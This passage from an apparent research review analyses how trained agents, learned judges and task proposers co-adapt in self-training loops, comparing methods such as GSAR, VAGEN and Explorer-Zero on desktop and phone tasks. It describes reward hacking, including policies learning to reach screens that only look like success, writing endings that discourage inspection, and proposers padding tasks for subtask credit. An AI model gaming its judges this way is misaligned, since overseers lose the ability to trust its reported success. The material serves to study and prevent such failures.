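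The search runs in periods, and one frozen judge marks every agent within a period. During that time, the system tests candidate judges on an anchor, a fixed set of items with human labels or test results. At the end of the period, the candidate with the best anchor score becomes the new judge, but the current judge stays if there is a tie. After a change of judge, the system deletes every record that depended on the old one. It re-marks old work only when the search returns to it.

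The anchor score is a cautious estimate of each candidate's true accuracy that accounts for how much the candidate has been tested. If a candidate has marked S items correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. Five correct out of five gives 0.61 and 90 out of 100 gives 0.84, so a short lucky streak ranks below a long, mostly correct record.

This arrangement keeps scores comparable within each period, because the same judge has marked all the agents being compared. It also limits the harm from replacing a judge: if every estimate is within η of the candidate judge's true accuracy on the anchor, the new judge's anchor accuracy can be at most 2η below the old one's. Each boundary comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, so re-marking adds at most twice the search's total number of evaluations.

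In paper writing, a search with a fixed reviewer ended with all 75 of the writer's validation papers accepted. That reviewer agreed with human decisions on 78% of the anchor set. When the system replaced reviewers, agreement was 91%, but this comparison is biased in favor of the replacements because the system had chosen them using the same anchor set.

A test on 548 other human-graded proofs is less decisive. Graders from the full system matched the human grade exactly on 67.3% of proofs, versus 56.0% when Iacob and colleagues turned off replacement. But graders from a second control, in which they evolved while the judge guiding the search stayed fixed, matched on 65.7%. Each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way.

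The coding results are the most informative because tests showed which patches worked. On 337 patches judged by both the final reviewer and an earlier one, the earlier reviewers accepted 89% of working patches and 85% of failing ones, while the final reviewer accepted 47% and 19%. The difference s − f rose from 0.04 to 0.28 on the same patches, so the judge itself had improved.

That improvement came too late to explain the system's main coding result. The system's best coding agent passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a search without a co-evolving reviewer. The search with the co-evolving reviewer found its best agent after only three replacements, when the reviewers' anchor score had risen from 0.03 to 0.22 but they were still accepting more than 80% of failing patches. A judge can therefore pass a test on labelled examples and remain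 nearly useless on the attempts that training produces. This may be partly because the anchor used patches from other models.

Iacob and colleagues try to close this gap by rewarding new judges for rejecting work that the displaced judge accepted. In paper reviewing, this corrected a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the fixed-judge search had accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at about 30%. The new reviewer's accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, down from 84%. The method assumes that all the work the old judge accepted was bad, and nobody checks whether it was. The final code reviewer faced a similar penalty, which may be why it rejected more than half of the working patches.

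### Updating without outside labels

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, tested updates that used no human labels or test results. Their system keeps the model's weights fixed and revises the written instructions of the policy and the judge over three rounds of work on a single office task. The judge opens files and queries applications to check what happened. A new judge replaces the old one only if a fixed reviewer model, comparing the two judges' reports on the same outputs, prefers the new judge's report whichever comes first.

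Hidden checks measured true success. On 600 tasks in business applications, the full system succeeded on 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the judge's instructions stayed fixed. On banking tasks, the figures were 49.5% and 47.1%. These gaps are about the size of the variation between runs, but the full system did better on both benchmarks and on a third.

Lin and colleagues also had the initial and updated judges choose from the same six finished outputs for each task in business applications. The updated judges' choices succeeded 4.6 percentage points more often. An update can therefore improve a judge even without outside labels.

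However, the policy had little opportunity to adapt to the judge in three rounds with fixed weights, and every task started afresh. The reviewer could also share the judge's misreadings. In one case, the judge mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failed output.

### Four choices in one word

Papers tend to compare a "frozen" judge with an "updated" one, but updating involves four separate choices. The source of the new labels determines whether an update adds new information. The frequency of updates determines how long the policy can exploit one judge and how long scores remain comparable. Sharing weights between the judge and the policy means that training the policy also changes the judge. Testing each new judge before it takes over can stop a bad update from reaching the policy.

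| Method | Source of new labels | When the judge changes | Shares weights with the policy? | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Huang and colleagues | The policy's most common answer | Whenever the policy changes | Yes | None |
| Agentic Self-Learning, Sun and colleagues | Apparently its own earlier marks, plus a few real labels late on | Every round, and whenever the policy trains | Yes | None |
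| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | How the system produced each response | Every round | No | None |
| RLAnything, Wang and colleagues | Human-written scripts and its own marks | Throughout training | No | None |
| EvoRS, Li and colleagues | A stronger model's diagnoses | At most every five steps | No; only the scoring program changes | Replay on recent responses |
| SCOPE, Kwan and colleagues | None | Never | No | Not needed |
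| Basic toy version, Sarr | The policy's outputs, without true labels | After every policy update | No | None |
| Slow toy version with corrections, Sarr | The same, plus a few true labels | After every tenth policy update | No | None |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues | Human labels or test results, used to select judges | At set boundaries | Same fixed model, partly shared code | Labelled anchor |
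| Verify by Doing, Lin and colleagues | The judge's own inspections | At most once a round | Same fixed model, separate instructions | A fixed reviewer model |

Seen this way, most of the results are compatible. The two clearest failures, R-Zero and the basic version of the toy experiment, updated the judge constantly without outside labels or a test. J-Zero also updated its judge often, but its labels did not come directly from the judge's scores. Frozen judges did best in SCOPE, where each task came with a new document, but soon stopped helping in J-Zero and the toy experiment. A reasonable hypothesis is that an update reduces co-adaptation when it carries evidence that the policy did little to shape, and hides it when it mainly teaches the judge to agree with the policy.

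Agentic Self-Learning fits this pattern least well. Its judge apparently learned from its own grades, yet the system performed better with judge training than without it. This may be because the judge shares weights with the policy and proposer, so training it could have repaired damage from their updates.

The hypothesis was formed after the results were known, and these systems also differ in their tasks, models and training length. With ten methods and four choices, other explanations would fit about as well.

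### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have varied these choices one at a time in a full loop with a proposer. A useful experiment would start with one policy and one judge, with separate weights, and give four versions the same tasks and compute:

- The frozen judge never changes.
- The self-labelled judge retrains every round on its own marks.
- The independently labelled judge retrains every round on new marks from people or from programs that inspect the machine.
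- The periodically refreshed judge uses the same new marks, but changes only every few rounds, and only if it beats the current judge on a separate labelled set.

Before training begins, the first two judges should receive as many outside labels as the last two get. Otherwise the last two might do better simply because they had more human data. Timing may also matter, since EvoRS's final scoring program worked less well when it was in place from the start.

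Keeping the tasks the same is difficult because a live proposer would respond to each judge differently. Researchers could first give all four versions the same recorded sequence of tasks, then repeat the experiment with the proposer switched on.

At several points in training, people and every saved judge would mark the same sample of attempts from each policy. No part of the loop would have access to the human marks, as with the hidden answers in Zhou's maths experiments. Comparing the marks would show whether a change in f came from the policy or the judge. With three runs of each version, three checkpoints and 100 attempts per checkpoint, people would have 3,600 attempts to mark for each half of the experiment. That would take about 2,800 hours at OSReward's rate, so hidden programs would have to do much of the marking.

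| Result on the hidden marks | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| The frozen judge trains the best policy, while the updated judges' scores rise without true success | Freeze the judge and guard against its known faults by other means |
| All three updated judges train better policies than the frozen one | The judge must keep learning, and can do so without new outside labels |
| Only the two judges with new outside labels beat the frozen one | Outside evidence is indispensable |
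| The refreshed judge beats the one that retrains every round | Slower changes, or the test before each change, prevent drift |
| All four succeed on recorded tasks and fail with a live proposer | The main weakness is the proposer, or the check on which tasks enter training |

If the refreshed judge performed best, a fifth version that changed on the same schedule but without a test would show whether the improvement came from the schedule or the test.

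## Do results from mathematics and code hold for agents that work on screens?

The clearest experiments on collapse used tasks that a machine can check. Lean accepts only valid proofs, and in *Survive or Collapse* the Python interpreter tested each task by running its program twice, and it supplied the answer. A desktop task has no built-in answer, so someone must write a check, or a judge must decide from screenshots and often from the agent's own account. In OSReward, the agent's account made judges lenient.

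The same failure mechanisms probably apply to agents that work on screens, because GRPO reinforces whatever the judge accepts, whether the task is arithmetic or a spreadsheet. The thresholds at which training fails are probably different. Training on Python tasks still worked with a gate that admitted 20% of invalid tasks, but that figure is a poor guide to how many bad desktop tasks would make training fail.

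### How screen tasks differ

Researchers have measured several differences between screen tasks and code, but not how each one affects co-adaptation in a full training loop. The direction of each effect is therefore an inference.

Hidden state should make co-adaptation more likely, because failures that a screenshot can't show may look like successes every time, giving the policy a consistent judging error to exploit. Withholding the agent's text from the judge doesn't solve this. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge that receives only the instruction and a video of the screen. It judged 84.7% of attempts correctly across Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android, but a video can't show the contents of an unopened file.

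Many tasks also have several acceptable end states. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two people re-marked the OSWorld attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the benchmark's scripts had rejected. They agreed that 34 were successes, about one in seven of all the agent's successes. One script rejected a photo named "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of accepted names included "Mount Hua.jpg" but not "Mount Huashan.jpg". False rejections like this push the policy toward the one solution the check accepts. They also benefit a proposer that is rewarded more when the policy appears to fail, so they too should make co-adaptation more likely.

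A new page layout on a live website may break a trick that the policy has learned, but it may also make a valid task impossible. *ENVS* (2026) excluded 55 of OSWorld's 368 tasks because they depended on logins, region-locked pages or similar services. Local software changes can also make agents less reliable. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, which describes a desktop system called ACuRL, reports that changing the software version, operating system or screen resolution cut an agent's success rate by up to 51% on the same tasks.

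Long trajectories probably increase the risk. An agent needs far fewer steps to reach a plausible screen and stop than to finish a long job, so it will produce convincing failures by chance more readily than successes. Stopping too early was already among the most common errors in ACuRL. Long records are also harder to judge. When Cui and colleagues gave the agent more steps, a judge that read the whole record became less accurate, while one that could inspect the machine did not.

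Attempts also take a long time to collect. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 Android emulators at once, yet collecting the attempts for one training step still took about 39 minutes. Pass rates are therefore estimated from few attempts, which should make it easier for a proposer to drift. Slow collection also keeps training short (80 steps in *GSAR* and up to 225 in *ACuRL*). This gives a policy less time to exploit its judge, so a run without collapse is weaker evidence of stability.

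Crashes add to the noise because unreliable software can make a task look harder than it is. If a task has one success in eight attempts and two of the failures were crashes, its pass rate is 1/8 with the crashes counted and 1/6 without them. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) excludes attempts spoiled by set-up or environment failures, and records attempts that reach the step limit separately from ordinary failures.

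Finally, some generated tasks are impossible. *GUI-360°* (2025) discarded tasks that depended on missing document templates or had no definite goal. Careful generation can make such tasks uncommon. People judged 94% of 144 ACuRL tasks valid, and *JarvisGUI* (2026) found 46 of 50 automatically combined tasks fully correct. But neither figure comes from a proposer trained to earn reward. A judge is wrong whenever it accepts an attempt at an impossible task, so a trained proposer that finds such tasks could make co-adaptation much worse.

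ACuRL reports a more encouraging result on desktop tasks. Its fixed judge compares the machine's starting and final states and must cite evidence for each requirement. The judge agreed with people on 96.6%, 89.1% and 95.6% of attempts in three successive rounds, even as the proposer adjusted the tasks to the policy. About 96 attempts per round are enough to rule out a collapse in the judge's accuracy, but not a small decline.

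### What eight attempts reveal

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and the policy has a true pass rate of 0.1 on a task. The chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table shows what a proposer would earn under two rewards. The difficulty reward is zero for a task that no attempt passes. Explorer-Zero's intermediate reward, 1 − |2p − 1|, is also calculated from eight attempts.

| Successes in eight attempts | Probability | Difficulty reward | Intermediate reward |
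|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 4% | At most 0.625 | Usually 0.75 |

The same task can therefore earn the highest possible difficulty reward or nothing, depending on luck. On average, it earns

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p = 0.57 − 0.10 = 0.47

With an exact pass rate, it would earn 0.90. With eight attempts, the formula peaks at a true pass rate of about 0.26, so training favors a proposer that writes easier tasks than the reward was designed to encourage. With 64 attempts, the peak would be at about 0.06.

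With few attempts per task, lenient judging can also raise the difficulty reward. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of failures on this task, which raises the judged pass rate from 0.10 to 0.28. If the system could measure pass rates exactly, the difficulty reward would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. With eight attempts, the average reward instead rises from 0.47 to 0.65, because false acceptances reduce the chance that no attempt passes. The difficulty reward can thus favour leniently judged tasks on a desktop, even though it would penalise them in a setting where the system can run many attempts.

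Eight failures also do not show that a task is impossible. A policy with a true pass rate of 0.1 needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that discards every task without a success will lose many of the hard tasks that the policy could have learned from.

Reusing earlier results helps with stored tasks but not with newly proposed ones, which have none. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running average of each desktop task's pass rate and gives each new group of attempts a weight of 0.2. If the policy's ability didn't change, this average would eventually be about as precise as averaging nine groups, or 72 attempts with eight per group.

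### Giving the judge something firmer to check

GSAR (August 2026) gives the judge an example screenshot of success. GPT-4o explores Android apps, writes tasks and attempts them, and a filter keeps the attempts that seem successful. The system saves the final screenshot of each kept attempt, and GPT-4o marks the elements that show the task is complete, such as a new entry in a list. During training, the judge receives the record of the policy's actions and compares its current screen with the marked screenshot.

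Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 315 AndroidWorld trajectories. Adding the reference raised the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL-32B judge from 76.8% to 92.1%. The published scores imply that the share of failures it accepted (f) fell from about 43% to 9%, while the share of successes it accepted (s) fell only from 95% to 93%.

They then trained UI-TARS-7B, a screen-based agent, on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the full benchmark of 116. Success rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR's rewards and to 32.8% with rewards from the benchmark's own programs. This is consistent with more accurate rewards training better policies, but the gains were only four and seven tasks, and the test included the training tasks.

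Results on their own 86-task benchmark give more reason for caution. UI-TARS improved by 23.2 points on the half used for training but by only 8.1 points overall. This implies that its score on the other half fell by about 7 points, or three tasks, so the gain evidently did not transfer to tasks it had not practised.

VAGEN, a system Cui and colleagues introduced in February 2026, lets the judge gather its own evidence. The judge starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough for a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it can run shell commands or Python code on the machine, or operate the applications itself.

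Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on OSWorld, running each on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other judges include ZeroGUI's, which uses only screenshots, and ProRe, which sends a separate agent to inspect the machine. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published scores, which compare the judges' verdicts with human marks.

| Judge | s, Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts | f, Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts | s, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts | f, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts |
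|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's method | 88% | 25% | 79% | 10% |
| ProRe | 91% | 19% | 82% | 9% |
| VAGEN | 95% | 11% | 90% | 5% |

VAGEN made the fewest errors of both kinds. But all three judges accepted at least twice as large a share of the stronger agent's failures as of the weaker agent's, which suggests that f could also rise as a policy improves.

For training, Cui and colleagues used a fixed set of 6,000 generated tasks with 16 attempts at each. UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved from 22.4% to 34.3% on OSWorld with VAGEN's rewards and to 30.5% with ProRe's. The gap between the two is about 14 OSWorld tasks. VAGEN's extra accuracy requires a lot of computation, because judging one pass through the training tasks would take about 1.5 million steps at the 15 steps per attempt it averaged on this agent.

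Explorer-Zero (October 2026) needs no model judge because its proposer demonstrates each task and saves the final state as the reference. A 4-billion-parameter agent improved from 17.1% to 85.1% on ALFWorld and from 7.0% to 42.9% on ScienceWorld. But none of the paper's environments uses a screen. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are text-based, and agents operate AppWorld through code.

Liu and colleagues also tested a proposer that wrote tasks without trying them. The system then treated the most common final state among the policy's attempts as the correct answer. On AppWorld, the 30-billion-parameter agent finished at 29.5%, compared with 45.8% when the proposer demonstrated each task. The full system, which also gave the policy credit for completing parts of a task, reached 59.7%. With the untested tasks, the agent improved early in training and then lost much of the gain, as happened with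 majority-vote labels in mathematics. This is some of the most direct evidence that such declines also affect agents acting in an environment, although the comparison changed both the tasks and how the system checked them.

### Could any of these serve as a strict gate?

A desktop gate would have to establish that the task is possible, that the instruction has a definite meaning, and that the check matches the instruction. For a question about a Python program's output, running the program establishes all three. None of the three systems establishes all three for a screen task.

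GSAR comes closest to checking that a task is possible, because GPT-4o must first appear to complete it. Only 45.7% of the tasks in AndroidWorld's apps, and 32.5% of those in other apps, produced an attempt good enough for fine-tuning. But a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it accepts a failed attempt, the screen from that attempt becomes the reference, and the policy is rewarded for reproducing it. Requiring a successful attempt also removes tasks that are too hard for GPT-4o, unless a person completes them.

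Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one reference can't represent every valid outcome, that some changes are hard to show on a screen, and that the judge may reward a question task before the agent has answered. So a policy could still learn to reach screens that only look like success. GSAR doesn't train its proposer on pass rates, so the proposer isn't directly rewarded for proposing tasks that allow this. But GSAR builds harder tasks from attempts that the filter accepted, which could spread the filter's mistakes.

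VAGEN judges attempts, but a system could use it as a gate by admitting a task only after VAGEN confirms a trial attempt. At f = 0.11, an impossible task would have an 11% chance of passing after one trial. With four trials and independent errors, the chance would rise to 37%, close to the 40% leak at which Python training collapsed.

Another weakness is that, to save effort, VAGEN can reach a verdict from the final screenshot and a summary of the actions, without inspecting the machine. Another model writes that summary from the agent's own text, including its descriptions of the screen. A policy could therefore learn to produce endings that seem too clear to need inspection. Inspecting the machine every time would reduce this risk but take more effort, and a trained proposer could still drift toward tasks whose outcomes VAGEN misreads.

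Explorer-Zero has the strongest proof that an outcome is reachable, because the proposer has reached it. But its AppWorld check compares only apps that changed during the demonstration and that the task mentions. An agent that completed the task and also deleted something in another app could still receive full reward. States would be harder to compare on a real desktop, where logs, timestamps and temporary files can change even when two agents do the same work. Saved states aren't fully reliable either. *ENVS* dropped 13 OSWorld tasks whose checks failed intermittently after a quick reset, usually because the snapshot hadn't restored some files.

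The proposer can also exploit the reward for subtasks. Each subtask adds 0.3, so a valid task with three subtasks earns 0.9 from them even if the policy never completes it, while the pass-rate reward cannot exceed 1. In one published example, the proposer earned credit for logging in, despite instructions not to count set-up steps. The share of proposals that passed the validity rules rose from about 45% to 80% during training, which may partly reflect better compliance with the rules. Liu and colleagues do have evidence that the proposer was not only padding its tasks, because a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task when the subtask reward was used.

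SCALECUA has the closest desktop equivalent to a strict gate. One model writes the task and a program to check it, a second reviews both, and a third tries the task on a live machine to test whether the goal is reachable and the program scores it correctly. Nearly 3,000 of more than 24,000 candidates passed every filter. Yet the checking programs agreed with human experts on only 82.5% of sampled attempts.

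Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, also have an agent try each task on real software and reject those that are impossible, ambiguous or already complete. This improves the supply of tasks, but a vision-language model still judges whether later attempts succeed, so the judge's blind spots remain.

### Which parts researchers have varied

Several published studies have varied one or two of the gate, the judge and the proposer in a desktop or phone environment, but none appears to have varied all three separately.

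| Study | Setting | What varied | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACuRL | Desktop | Adaptive or random task generation | Other judges and gates during training |
| GSAR, Zhang and colleagues | Phone | The judge's evidence | Other proposers and gates |
| VAGEN, Cui and colleagues | Desktop | The judge | A live proposer or different gates |
| SCALECUA, Lv and colleagues | Desktop | Presence of the whole task-generation system | Separate effects of its proposer, gate and checks on the policy |
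| RLAnything, Wang and colleagues | Desktop | Judge training, then task adaptation as well | Task adaptation with a fixed judge, or a different gate |
| Verify by Doing, Lin and colleagues | Office and business tasks | The judge's inspections and its updates, separately | A proposer, a gate or changes to the policy's weights |

ACuRL has the clearest test of a proposer. After three rounds, the success rate in LibreOffice Impress was 40.7% when the proposer used the policy's results and 36.4% when it generated tasks at random, with the same judge in both cases. Lin and colleagues most clearly separate the effects of two features of a judge. The average score fell on every set of tasks when they froze the judge's instructions, and also when they removed its inspections.

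*VeriFine* (2026) comes closer to separating the judge from the choice of tasks, but it concerns reasoning about physical environments. It compared random task selection with judge-guided selection, using the same judge for both, and repeated the comparison with successive versions of the judge. Guided selection outperformed random selection each time. However, the judge still helped choose the tasks as well as marking the attempts, and the experiment did not vary an independent gate.
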